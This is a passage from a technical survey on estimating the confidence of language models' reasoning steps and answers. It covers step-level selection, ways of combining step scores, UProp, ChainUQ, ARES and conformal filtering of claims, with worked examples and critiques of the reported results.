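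The group tested the method on five small Qwen and Llama models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The program chose among two, four or eight versions of each step. On 500 competition problems, accuracy was higher than with a single chain in which the model always picks the most likely token. In several cases it also matched or beat a majority vote among the same number of complete chains. Two versions per step were enough to improve accuracy. On GSM8K questions in Danish, where the models were much weaker, accuracy rose up to fourfold for one model.

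But on 100 of the problems, with 16 versions per step, accuracy was highest when the program chose the most certain version only during the first one to five steps and then let the model write freely. Legrand and colleagues suggest that the early steps fix the plan of the solution, and that too much selection for confidence makes the chains brittle. Another possible cause is that a step that only repeats earlier text is very predictable, so it would get a high score without making progress.

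Ni and colleagues had worse results when they chose every step by score. They generated five versions of each step and kept the highest-scoring one. Qwen3-8B then answered 49.9% of the questions correctly with their best head and 46% to 49% with process reward models, while a single ordinary chain averaged 59.8%. This is probably because they raised the sampling temperature to 1.5 to get more varied versions, which also produces more bad ones.

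The later paper used beam search, keeping the five best partial chains at each step instead of one. Accuracy across seven datasets averaged 76.6% with the best probe, 71.6% with the better of two process reward models, and 67.6% with a single chain. Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 86.8% on MATH, but one of the largest gains, from 74.1% to 95.6%, came when DeepSeek-R1 had to decide whether a proof was correct.

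A more cautious use is to let the model finish several chains and pick the one whose weakest step has the best score. With ten chains per question (five for planning), the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B was:

| How the program picks the chain | Right answers |
| --- | --- |
| No choice, a single chain | 59.8% |
| Fewest steps | 61.9% |
| Token probability | 62.7% |
| Best process reward model | 61.5% |
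| Best uncertainty head | 62.8% |
| A perfect choice | 72.1% |

All the methods achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Token probability did as well as the trained head, although it was far worse at finding wrong steps, and choosing the shortest chain did nearly as well. Better detection of wrong steps therefore doesn't automatically lead to better answers.

Step scores can also guide where to spend extra effort. *Rethinking Stepwise Model Routing* (2026), a study of questions about tables, uses the entropy of the current step to decide whether the same model or a different one should write the next step. Wen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 inspect only the steps that their method flagged as most uncertain and send comments to the model that wrote them. On precalculus problems, Llama 3.1 8B was right 33% of the time with one response, 43% with a majority vote and 51% after a revision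 based on comments on the most uncertain 10% of steps. When GPT-5.6 inspected the most uncertain 20%, accuracy was 54%, the same as when the steps were chosen by token probability. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the stronger model's comments, and a better signal helps mainly when only a few steps can be inspected.

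## Combining the confidence of steps into confidence in the answer

Process reward models and uncertainty heads score single steps, but users mostly want to know how far to trust the answer. The simplest way to get from the steps to the answer is to multiply the step confidences, following the chain rule of probability:

P(all steps right) = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right | step 1 right) × … × P(step T right | steps 1 to T−1 right)

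Multiplying the steps' confidences gives a sound estimate of confidence in the answer if the answer depends on every step and each confidence is the probability that the step is right given that all earlier steps are. Ten steps at 0.95 then give 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, and twenty give 0.36, so a long chain can be more likely wrong than right even when each step is very likely right.

If step 1 of the faulty chain takes the miscopied digit's confidence of 0.3, and steps 2 and 3 have confidences of 0.9 and 0.99, the product is about 0.27.

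### When the step confidences are unconditional

The 0.95 might instead be unconditional, meaning the share of all chains in which that step is right, whether or not the earlier steps were. Ten such numbers don't determine the chance that all ten steps are right, because that also depends on whether errors tend to occur in the same chains.

The chance can't be above 0.95, because a chain with ten right steps also has a right first step. It reaches 0.95 if errors always come together, so that 5% of chains have every step wrong and the rest have none wrong. It can't be below 0.50 either. Each step is wrong in 5% of chains, so ten steps can spoil at most 10 × 5% = 50% of them, and they spoil that many only if no chain has more than one error. In general:

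1 − sum over steps of (1 − pₜ) ≤ P(all steps right) ≤ smallest pₜ

Here pₜ is the unconditional probability that step t is correct, and the left side is set to 0 if it is negative. For twenty steps at 0.95 each, the probability that every step is correct can be anywhere from 0 to 0.95, a range too wide to be of much use. If errors are independent, that probability is the product of the pₜ.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use a coin toss to show that multiplying perfectly calibrated step confidences can give a badly wrong estimate of the chance that every step succeeds. Suppose one toss decides two steps, and both succeed on heads and fail on tails. A confidence of 0.5 is calibrated for each step, and the product is 0.25, but both steps succeed half the time. If step 2 instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 0.25, but the steps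 never succeed together.

They also work out how dependence changes the number that belongs in the product. Let R be the chance that all the steps before step k are right, and let ρ be the correlation between that event and step k being right. Then:

P(step k right | all earlier steps right) = pₖ + ρ × √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) × √((1 − R)/R)

With pₖ = 0.95 and a weak correlation of 0.2, the chance that step k is correct given no earlier errors is 0.965 if 90% of chains are still free of errors, and 0.986 if only 60% are. The same correlation therefore has a larger effect late in a long chain.

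Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between step errors in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks in which the model acts and reads the result. For both models they tested, errors tended to occur in the same runs, so beyond the first few steps, multiplying each step's unconditional chance of being correct underestimated the chance that all the steps were correct. With chains of questions, they found a small positive correlation in only one of four conditions, and it was barely distinguishable from zero. If errors cluster and the product of step confidences is still too high, the step confidences themselves must be too high.

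Whether a score is conditional depends on how developers trained or prompted the scorer. Ye and colleagues' judge evaluates only the latest transition, so its score is roughly conditional. A scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's labels estimates the chance that the final answer is right, so its last score already covers the whole chain, and multiplying all its scores would count the same doubts repeatedly. This probably explains why, in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), using only the last step's score worked much better for scorers trained on such labels than for those trained on PRM800K's human labels.

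### Where the product misleads

The product of the step confidences estimates the chance that a chain contains no mistakes, which can differ greatly from the chance that the answer is right.

- **A second derivation.** Suppose a model solves the equation once by cross-multiplying and once by turning both fractions upside down, and each derivation is right with probability 0.8. Both end in x = 14. Multiplying everything gives 0.64, so the extra work seems to make the answer less certain. But if the errors are independent, either both derivations are right (0.64) or both are wrong and happen to agree (at most 0.04). The answer is therefore right with a probability of at least 0.64/0.68 = 0.94.
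- **A correction.** The model writes 3/5, notices the slip and continues with 2/5. The low confidence of the withdrawn step still pulls the product down.
- **An unused step.** A side remark with confidence 0.5 halves the product even if nothing later relies on it.
- **A harmless mistake.** If the question only asks whether x is greater than 10, a slip that gives x = 15 still leads to the right answer. Mistakes of some kind are common in chains that end well, as the expert annotations for ProcessBench showed.

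A list of steps records only their order, so a program can't distinguish these cases from the list alone. A graph of premises also records which earlier claims each claim relies on, as the links in Mukherjee and colleagues' method do. The program can then start at the answer, follow the links backwards and multiply only the confidences of the claims it reaches, which excludes the side remark and the withdrawn 3/5.

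If the graph marks the two derivations as alternatives, the program can combine them as above instead of multiplying their confidences. It can also identify what they share. If both rely on the same copied fraction, which has confidence 0.9, the confidence in the answer is about 0.9 × 0.94 = 0.85, and further derivations from that copy cannot raise it above 0.9.

The graph helps less with mistakes that leave the answer correct. One can also check the answer directly, for example by substituting x = 14 into the fraction to get 14/35 = 2/5. This check uses only the question and the answer, so it supports x = 14 even if the derivation contains an error. But many questions have no such check, and for those, two errors that cancel out would still lower the confidence in the answer.

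The graph also has to be correct, and even GPT-4o missed some premises in Mukherjee and colleagues' tests. A missing link removes a necessary step from the product, so the answer looks more reliable than it is. The program also needs the confidence of each claim given its premises, which You and colleagues' ARES tries to supply.

### The minimum and the average

Many papers avoid the product and take the lowest step confidence, the average or the geometric mean. The rules differ a good deal, as two invented chains show:

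| Rule | Ten steps at 0.95 | Nine steps at 0.99, one at 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Geometric mean | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.92 |

For unconditional chances, the minimum is the upper bound derived above, so it is exact only if every chain with an error has one in the weakest step. The two averages don't estimate the chance that the chain is right, and a single bad step barely lowers them. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) uses the geometric mean because it penalizes a weak step mildly, and a weak step doesn't always make the chain wrong. The names can also mislead, since the "product" strategy in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) is the geometric mean.

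A practical drawback of the product is that it depends on how a program splits the text into steps. In Cochran's test, the median Qwen2.5-7B chain had 7 or 25 steps, depending on the splitting rule. If a scorer gave every step 0.95, the product for the same text would be 0.70 with 7 steps and 0.28 with 25, while the minimum and the average would both stay at 0.95.

*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) provides the broadest side-by-side test of ways to combine step scores. Its process reward models read each solution to a mathematics problem both forwards and backwards, then pick the best of 8 to 128 solutions. Averaging the step scores gave a mean accuracy of 47.5%, compared with 47.3% for taking the minimum, 47.0% for multiplying them and 45.9% for taking the maximum. These figures cover three solution writers, three sizes of reward model, three training objectives and two benchmarks.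 The first three methods are too close to separate, and the paper adopts the minimum on the grounds that one error invalidates a proof.

The choice matters more for judging the reasoning itself. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) found that the minimum beat both averages by a large margin for judging whether a solution's steps are valid. For judging whether they are redundant, the averages did slightly better than taking the most redundant step. The paper suggests that the redundancy scores are noisier and that averaging smooths them. The minimum is generally sensitive to noise, because one badly scored step can determine the whole result.

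It is also unclear which steps should count for agents, which are models that work in several turns, running commands or searches and reading the results. *GRUET* (2026) reports that when Qwen3.5-35B-A3B attempted software repairs, it was more uncertain in failed runs than in successful ones, mainly in the first tenth and the last quarter of the run. The paper therefore tests rules that average uncertainty over only the beginning or the end. *Last Step Matters* (2026), however, concludes that early uncertainty can't predict failure in long runs. The two papers use different benchmarks, and the best steps to use may vary with the task.

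### UProp: doubt inherited from earlier decisions

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, try to measure how much of an agent's doubt comes from its earlier decisions. They split the entropy of each decision into two parts:

doubt at step t = H(step t | all earlier steps) + sum over earlier steps i of I(step t; step i | the steps between them)

The first part is the model's uncertainty at that point, with the earlier steps fixed. In the second part, I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one decision reduces uncertainty about another.

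In the running example, suppose the model's only possible error is the miscopy in step 1. Once the model has written the fraction, step 3 is certain, so its own uncertainty is 0. But before the model starts, step 3 could be x = 14 with probability 0.7 or x = 21/4 with probability 0.3. This gives an entropy of 0.61, all inherited from step 1.

The exact inherited part would require the probability of a decision over every possible path to it, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the run. The group therefore estimates it from samples:

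1. The model writes ten versions of the first decision, and the program picks one at random.
2. The program continues from that decision, has the model write ten versions of the next one, and repeats this until the run ends.
3. For each step, the model's own doubt is the average of −ln(probability) over the ten versions.
4. The inherited doubt depends on how much the ten versions of each earlier decision resemble the one the program picked, according to a simple text comparison. The more they differ, the more doubt later steps inherit.
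5. The program repeats all this for ten runs, corrects each run's total for its length and averages the results.

The group tested this on tasks in a Linux system and on yes/no questions that the agent answers by searching Wikipedia. The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, averaged over five models. The other methods average the uncertainty over the steps, using the same samples.

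| Method | Linux tasks | Yes/no questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.575 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.738 | 0.574 |
| Average of −ln(probability) | 0.748 | 0.593 |
| UProp | 0.771 | 0.628 |

UProp beats the best alternative on both, by 0.023 and 0.035. Its lead varies by model. On the Linux tasks, it was 0.048 for Gemma-2-27B, but the simple average did slightly better for Qwen2.5-72B. No method does much better than chance on the yes/no questions. All the methods also need a lot of sampling, with ten runs per question and ten versions of every decision.

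Duan and colleagues credit the gain to the doubt inherited from earlier steps, and removing that part lowered the AUROC on the Linux tasks by 0.044 to 0.067, depending on the model. Without it, UProp's mean AUROC was 0.718, which is lower than that of the simple average in the table, so this comparison overstates how much inherited doubt contributes.

The formulas also give reasons to doubt the explanation. The estimate in part 4 depends only on the earlier decision, not the current one. If the agent was uncertain which folder to open first, and the choice made no difference later, the true mutual information would be zero, but UProp would still carry that uncertainty forward.

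Adding up the doubts of all the steps also counts the same doubt more than once. In the running example, the only uncertain event is the copying, so the entropy of the whole chain is 0.61. Each of the three steps has a total doubt of 0.61, so their sum is 1.83. The paper's convergence proof treats this sum as equal to the entropy of the chain, but that holds only if the decisions are independent, in which case no step inherits doubt from another.

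The correction for length changes the score again:

score of a run = sum of (own + inherited) / sum of (1 + inherited/own)

This is a weighted average of the steps' own doubts, where a step's weight grows with the ratio of its inherited doubt to its own doubt. Suppose step 1's own doubt is 0.6, and step 2's own doubt is 0.1 with an inherited doubt of 0.6. The score is 1.3/8 = 0.16. Without the inherited doubt, it would be 0.7/2 = 0.35, so inheriting doubt makes the run look safer. UProp's better results may therefore come from a useful weighting of steps, and they don't show that it carries doubt forward correctly.

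### Recurrent Confidence Chain: a fading average

Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, aim at the same problem with a single chain and no extra sampling. They worry that confident later steps hide an early doubt. Their method compares the embeddings of the tokens in each step with those in the step before, and keeps only the token pairs with a strong link. The step confidence q is the average probability of the linked tokens, which leaves out filler such as polite phrases. The method then updates a running confidence p after every step:

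pᵢ = δ × qᵢ + (1 − δ) × pᵢ₋₁

Attention therefore determines which tokens count within a step, while the fixed number δ sets how much the earlier steps count. With δ = 0.4 and step confidences of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.99, the running confidence goes from 0.30 to 0.54 to 0.72. After ten more steps at 0.99, it would be 0.99, and the miscopied digit would barely affect it. The product of the step confidences would still be below 0.3. A smaller δ makes the effect of early steps fade more slowly, but this only delays the problem the method was designed to solve.

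Mao and Venkat tested calibration on mathematics questions from the GAOKAO, China's university entrance exam, and on CLadder, a benchmark of causal reasoning. The table shows the expected calibration error in per cent.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, GAOKAO | Qwen3-8B, CLadder | Gemma 3 12B, GAOKAO | Gemma 3 12B, CLadder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average token probability | 14.0 | 12.6 | 14.3 | 11.3 |
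| Agreement between samples | 12.2 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 15.3 |
| Attention Chain, an earlier method | 10.1 | 6.4 | 13.4 | 10.1 |
| Recurrent Confidence Chain | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 11.0 |

The improvement on the exam questions is large, but some of it may come from tuning δ on the same questions. The best values of δ lay between 0.2 and 0.6 and varied with the model and the dataset, and the paper doesn't describe choosing δ on separate questions. The paper also reports no AUROC, so it isn't clear how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

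### ChainUQ: confidence in the answer plus evidence from the steps

In *ChainUQ*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate the answer's confidence directly and then adjust it with a trained calibrator, instead of deriving it from the steps by a fixed rule.

A small network first reads the hidden states of the model that wrote the chain, with the tokens of the conclusion marked, and returns a raw confidence in the answer. The calibrator combines this number with evidence about the chain, including the average, lowest and highest step confidence, the token probabilities, and how far the hidden states of the reasoning differ from those of the conclusion. It also uses the verdicts of a judge, Mistral-Small-24B, on whether each step is supported by the source text, fits the earlier steps and helps the conclusion.

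The calibrator produces one score from the raw confidence alone and another that also uses the evidence, and mixes them:

confidence = α × score with evidence + (1 − α) × score without evidence

The method takes a weighted average of the scores with and without the evidence, where α is the weight on the score with evidence. It learns a separate α for different ranges of that score. If the score is 0.9 without the evidence and 0.5 with it, and α is 0.75, the result is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.6. A final adjustment then matches the result to observed accuracy.

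The raw confidence of Llama 3.1 8B's answers was only slightly better than that of earlier networks of the same size. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the AUROC was 0.759, compared with 0.749 for the best alternative. The calibrator made a bigger difference. The next table shows the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The middle columns compare a calibrator that sees only the raw confidence with one that also sees the evidence.

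| Questions | Raw confidence only | With evidence from the steps | What graded the answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 0.157 | 0.049 | Judge model |
| MuSiQue | 0.224 | 0.159 | Judge model |
| bAbI | 0.197 | 0.148 | Judge model |
| StrategyQA | 0.111 | 0.109 | Exact match |

The gain nearly vanishes on StrategyQA, the only dataset where a program graded the answers by exact match. On the other three, the same judge model graded the answers and assessed the steps. If it wrongly rejects an answer, it probably also rates some of the steps behind it poorly, so the evidence may predict both the judge's grade and whether the answer is actually correct. StrategyQA also had less room for improvement, since most of Llama's answers were right. Yu and colleagues checked the judge against two larger models, which agreed with it in more than 91% of cases. This makes gross grading errors unlikely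 but doesn't rule out mistakes that all three models share.

ChainUQ needs the judge every time it runs, so a 24-billion-parameter model has to read the output of an 8-billion-parameter model. The calibrator also needs labelled examples from each new dataset, although the first network can be reused unchanged. The paper's ablations remove parts of that network but never the judge's verdicts, so it isn't clear how much of the gain would remain without the verdicts, or how well they would do alone.

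## Scoring each step only on claims already accepted

In Mukherjee and colleagues' method, a program rejects every step that relies on a rejected premise. It treats each judge's verdict as certain, although the judges are often wrong or unsure. ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability), by You and colleagues, uses probabilities instead, so if a claim seems 80% likely to be sound, later steps can rely on it 80% of the time.

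ARES needs an entailment model, meaning any program that takes premises and a claim and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the premises support the claim. In the paper's example, Sarah puts on her running shoes and stretches by the sidewalk as the sun sets. These premises might support "Sarah is going for an evening run" with a score of 0.85. They neither support nor refute "Sarah lives in Philadelphia", so a low score means only that the premises don't establish the claim.

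### How ARES scores a step

A single run goes through the chain once:

1. The program draws a set of accepted givens. Each given has a prior probability of being sound, which the user chooses, and enters the set with that probability.
2. The entailment model scores how strongly this set supports the first derived claim.
3. The program admits the claim to the set with a probability equal to its score. A claim that scores 0.8 enters in 80% of runs.
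4. The program scores the next claim against the updated set, and continues in this way to the end of the chain.

The program repeats this many times, and a claim's final score is the average of its entailment scores over all the runs. When a run leaves a claim out, the program also leaves it out of the entailment model's input for the rest of that run, so the claim can't support later steps.

The average estimates this exact score for the k-th derived claim:

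τₖ = sum over all selections α of E(C(α), claim k) × Pr(α)

Here α is a list of ones and zeros that records which earlier claims are in the set, C(α) is the set itself, and E is the entailment model. For the givens, the probability of a selection is

Pr(α) = product over givens i of pᵢ^αᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − αᵢ)

A given with a prior of 0.95 therefore contributes a factor of 0.95 if it is in the set and 0.05 if it isn't. Each derived claim contributes a factor in the same way, with its entailment score in place of the prior. With three givens, there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible selections of the claims before the tenth derived claim and about 4.5 quadrillion before the fiftieth, so ARES samples selections instead of going through them all.

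### The faulty chain under ARES

The table applies this to the running example with invented entailment scores, and assumes that every run includes all the givens.

| Claim | Score if the previous claim is in the set | Score if it isn't | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x/(3x−7) = 3/5 | – | – | 0.05 |
| 5x = 9x − 20 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.029 |
| x = 5 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.029 × 0.95 + 0.971 × 0.02 = 0.047 |

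The miscopied fraction enters the set of accepted claims in only 5% of runs, and the next equation scores low even in those. A judge that read all the preceding text would give x = 5 a score of 0.95. ARES gives it only 0.047 because the equation above it is almost never in the set.

Multiplying the scores down the chain would give 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.0095, the chance that all three claims enter the set in the same run. The ARES score measures how well the accepted claims support a single claim, so an unused side remark or a mistake that is later withdrawn has little effect on later scores. A second derivation of a result raises the score of a claim that relies on it, but lowers the product. If a chain derives x = 14 in two ways, and each result independently enters the set with probability 0.8, at least one is in the set in 96% of runs. A closing line "so the answer is 14" would then score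 about 0.96, while the product would give 0.64.

The 0.96 depends on the two admissions being independent. The program does draw them independently, but the entailment model may make the same mistake both times. The procedure also gives higher scores to repeated claims. Suppose a chain states an unsupported claim three times, and the claim scores 0.3 whenever no copy of it is in the set. In 51% of runs, at least one of the first two copies enters the set and fully supports the third, which raises the third copy's score to 0.66. Reasoning models often restate things, so this could matter in practice.

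### How many runs it takes, and what they guarantee

The number of runs follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value. After N runs, the chance that one step's average is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Adding up this chance over m steps and requiring the total to be at most δ gives

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

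For ten steps, an error of at most 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, N is 300. Each run scores ten claims, so this takes 3,000 calls to the entailment model. The number of runs grows slowly with chain length (381 for 50 steps), but halving the allowed error quadruples it.

The program needs fewer calls than the formula implies because it stores each score and reuses it when the same claim comes up with the same set of premises. In tests by You and colleagues, it needed between 3% and 31% as many. They also tried much cruder estimates, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.4 with δ = 0.1. This cut the runs per step for a ten-step chain from 265 to 17, and accuracy on their two artificial benchmarks hardly changed. On PRMBench, the benchmark of planted errors, accuracy fell from 0.640 to 0.595.

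The paper describes its result as a certified guarantee of soundness, but the guarantee covers only sampling error. With probability 1 − δ, every average is within ε of the score that infinitely many runs would give with the same entailment model. If that model accepts 5x = 9x − 20 as a consequence of the fraction, ARES will give the false equation a high score, and more runs will make that score more precise without correcting it.

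In the experiments, the entailment model was a language model that chose one of seven labels. A fixed table converted each label to a number, from 1.0 for "very likely" through 0.5 for "neutral" to 0 for "very unlikely". These numbers are not guaranteed to be calibrated. If the model labels a claim "neutral" because the premises have no bearing on it, the claim still enters the set of accepted claims in half of the runs.

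Wang and colleagues object that forward judges may give the low score to a later step than the one that caused the error. This objection also applies to ARES, which works only forwards.

### Results on four benchmarks

You et al. tested ARES on two benchmarks of mostly natural reasoning, PRMBench and DeltaBench, and on two that they built. ClaimTrees has chains of abstract rules such as "if I have VD, I can derive H3", with one necessary rule missing, so every step from the gap onwards is unsound. CaptainCookRecipes does the same with cooking instructions and a missing ingredient.

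The cut-off for turning scores into verdicts was the one that worked best on part of the labelled data, and it was tested on the rest. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for sound and unsound steps. "Preceding text" means the same entailment model judged each step given everything before it, and "whole chain" means a judge labelled all the steps at once.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini: ARES | Preceding text | Whole chain | Qwen3-4B: ARES | Preceding text | Whole chain |
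| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRMBench | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.643 | 0.636 | 0.641 | 0.675 |
| DeltaBench | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.381 | 0.498 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| ClaimTrees | 0.903 | 0.491 | 0.628 | 0.723 | 0.480 | 0.502 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | 0.633 | 0.428 | 0.530 | 0.517 | 0.384 | 0.366 |

ARES averages 72.1% over the four benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, the paper's headline figure, and about 59% with Qwen3-4B. On PRMBench, the plain judge matched ARES with GPT-4o-mini and beat it with Qwen3-4B. On DeltaBench, ARES gained 0.009 over judging each step on the preceding text, well within the variation between test splits. You et al. point out that natural datasets contain few propagated errors and don't always label them, which leaves ARES little room to help.

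Scoring each step only on claims already accepted helped a great deal where propagated errors dominate. One ClaimTrees chain uses a nonexistent rule, "AZ gives SG", and then a genuine one, "SG gives C6". ARES gave both steps 0, while the whole-chain judge rejected the first and accepted the second. From chains of 5 steps to chains of 50, the judge's macro-F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.39, while that of ARES went from 0.87 to 0.89.

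But ClaimTrees suits ARES unusually well. Its labels count every step after the gap as unsound, as ARES does, and the entailment model only has to check whether a rule is on a list. When the group inserted false rules that no later step used, the whole-chain judge did as well as ARES, so ARES's advantage comes from cases where errors propagate to later steps.

The probabilities added little on these chains. The group also ran ARES with an entailment model that answered only yes or no. With all the givens included, every run is then identical, so one pass through the chain is enough. This version scored 0.96 on ten-step chains, against 0.94 for the version with probabilities, and the two were level at 50 steps. Hiding rejected claims from the entailment model seems to account for nearly all the gain, and Mukherjee and colleagues' program has much the same effect. Probabilities may help more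 where entailment is a matter of degree.

Replacing the language model with a process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, gave a similar pattern. On ten-step ClaimTrees chains, the reward model scored 0.594 alone and 0.733 inside ARES. On PRMBench, which is closer to the reward model's training data, it scored 0.749 alone and 0.736 inside ARES.

The group also had each method choose between a correct PRMBench solution and a version with planted errors, using only the score of the last step. ARES chose correctly 66% of the time, and no other method exceeded 31%. Guessing would give 50%, so the other methods probably gave many pairs the same score and got no credit for ties. When the methods used the average score over all steps instead, the one that judged each step on the preceding text chose correctly 79% of the time and ARES 73%.

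### Conformal prediction from the beginning

ARES's bound doesn't cover how often an accepted step is wrong, but a statistical technique called *conformal prediction* does offer such a guarantee. It uses a set of examples with known outcomes, called the calibration set, to turn any score, however crude, into a rule with a known error rate.

It relies on a fact about ranks. Suppose nine past cases and one new case come from the same source, and each has a number. If nothing sets the new case apart, its number is equally likely to take any rank among the ten, so it has a 20% chance of being one of the two lowest. This holds whatever the numbers mean and however they are distributed.

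To apply this to a model's responses, a program splits each response into claims, gives every claim a risk score, and removes those that score above a cut-off. To calibrate the cut-off, people check nine past responses, and the program works out each response's tolerance, which is how high the cut-off could go before a wrong claim got through. Suppose four responses have tolerances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the other five have no wrong claims, so any cut-off would work for them.

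If the program sets the cut-off just below the second-lowest tolerance, 0.4, it is safe for eight of the nine. A wrong claim can survive in a new response only if that response's tolerance is below 0.4, which would make it one of the two lowest of the ten. So the chance that every surviving claim is right is at least 80%. In general, with n checked responses and a permitted error rate α, the cut-off must be safe for at least

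⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

of them, where the brackets mean rounding up. For α = 0.1 and 50 responses, this is 46. For α = 0.01 it is 51, which is more than there are, so the program can only remove everything. An error rate of 1% requires at least 99 checked responses.

The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration responses and the new one is equally likely. This holds if all the responses are drawn independently, using the same model and the same mix of questions.

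### Removing claims together with what depends on them

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses conformal prediction to filter a language model's claims, treating each claim as separate. That makes sense for a biography, where a wrong birthplace doesn't affect a correct list of books. In a derivation, the filter could delete 5x = 6x − 14 but keep x = 14, which would then have no support.

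In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) therefore use a stricter standard than truth. *Coherent factuality* requires that each surviving claim can be deduced from the question, an accepted body of knowledge and the surviving claims before it. They let human annotators judge what counts as deducible, because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a pupil.

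Their filter works like this:

1. GPT-4 splits the response into claims, and GPT-4o lists which earlier claims each one depends on. The result is a graph of premises.
2. GPT-4 writes five other responses to the same question. The fewer of them contain a claim, the higher its risk. An optional variant also takes into account the risk of the claims that depend on it.
3. The program removes every claim whose risk is above the cut-off.
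4. It then removes every remaining claim that has lost a premise, directly or through other claims.

Suppose, for illustration, that the claims in the correct chain have risks of 0 for x/(3x−7) = 2/5, 0.6 for 5x = 6x − 14 and 0.2 for x = 14. The middle claim's risk is high only because most of the other responses rearrange the equation differently. With the cut-off just below 0.4, the program removes 5x = 6x − 14 because its risk is too high, then removes x = 14 because that claim was its premise. Only the copied fraction remains. In the faulty chain, the risks might be 0.8, 1 and 0.8, and the program would remove every claim.

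Rubin-Toles and colleagues prove that if the data are exchangeable, the filtered response is coherently factual with probability at least 1 − α. They also prove that if the graphs are accurate and each response contains an error, this probability is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the filter isn't much stricter than it has to be. The lower limit holds even for bad graphs. A bad graph allows incoherent sets of claims in the calibration responses, which lowers their tolerances and makes the filter stricter.

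That robustness depends on people checking the sets of claims that survive. The group also used a less laborious procedure, in which people label each claim once, assuming its premises are true, and the graph is used to work out whether a set of claims is correct. This makes the results depend on the graph again. On the MATH problems, a filter calibrated with these labels still met its targets when people checked the surviving sets directly. On another dataset, FELM, the group had only these labels and saw some miscalibration.

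All ten GPT-4o graphs they examined met their definition of a valid graph, but only four of ten from Llama 3.1 70B did. GPT-4o had trouble with longer responses, which is a concern for reasoning models because their chains are far longer than these responses.

Unlike ARES's bound, the conformal guarantee is about correctness as people judge it, but it holds only on average over responses. If a filter has 90% coverage, all the surviving claims are correct in 90% of responses, but that figure might be 99% for easy questions and 60% for hard ones. The guarantee also gives no probability that a particular step is correct, and an empty response counts as correct.

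### How much text survives

With 50 calibration examples from MATH, the filter reached 90% coverage and kept close to 80% of the claims. At 85% coverage, it kept nearly 90%. Without filtering, 28% of the responses contained an error. Filtering with a simpler graph, in which each claim depends only on the one before it, mostly kept fewer claims.

However, filtering often removed the final answer. At a target of 90%, only 64% of the error-free filtered responses still contained a correct final answer, the same share as when the filter ignored dependencies between claims. To address this, the group gave the filtered response back to the model and asked it to fill the gaps. The share of responses with an error fell from 28% to about 11%, compared with 17% when the filter ignored dependencies.

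Later results are less encouraging for strict error targets. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) tested the same filter on GPT-5-mini's solutions to 202 MATH problems. The solutions were fully correct for 81% of the problems. At a target error rate of 3%, the filter kept an average of 0.73 claims per solution out of 7.3, or one in ten.

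The risk score is largely responsible. In one case, all 12 claims of a solution were correct, but the solution used Vieta's formulas, which relate an equation's coefficients to its solutions. The model seldom used them in its other responses, so key steps received high risk scores and the filter, set to a 6% error rate, removed the entire solution. Because rejecting a claim also rejects everything that depends on it, one wrong rejection near the start of a chain can remove many correct claims. ARES has the same weakness, since later steps can't use a sound claim that the entailment model has rejected.

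Hittesdorf and colleagues trained a better risk score. The filter contains hard yes/no decisions, which standard training methods can't optimise, so they replaced them with smooth approximations during training and used the original filter afterwards. The conformal guarantee allows this, because it holds for any risk score that is fixed before calibration. (ARES scores could serve for the same reason.)

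With the trained score, the filter kept 1.76 claims per problem at the 3% error rate, more than twice as many as before but only a quarter of a typical solution. It kept 9 of the 12 claims in the Vieta solution. At error rates of 2% and below, it removed every claim, which the group attributes to the small calibration set.

Two of the most influential inputs to the trained score were a claim's position in the chain and how well it connects to other claims, neither of which is evidence that the claim is true. The group acknowledges that the score may not generalize to reasoning that is well structured but wrong. The guarantee would still hold after recalibration on such data, but the filter would probably keep fewer claims.

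On a question-answering dataset, the original filter kept only 17% of claims on average and often kept none, according to Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*. Their method decides during generation when to stop. After each new claim, it computes

score = learned estimate of the risk that the chain contains an error + λ × number of claims

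and stops when the score passes a calibrated cut-off. The fixed charge λ for each claim is there so that the score never falls as the chain grows. If it could fall, a chain might cross the cut-off and come back, and the guarantee would fail. The charge also means that a long chain will eventually stop even if every claim in it looks sound.

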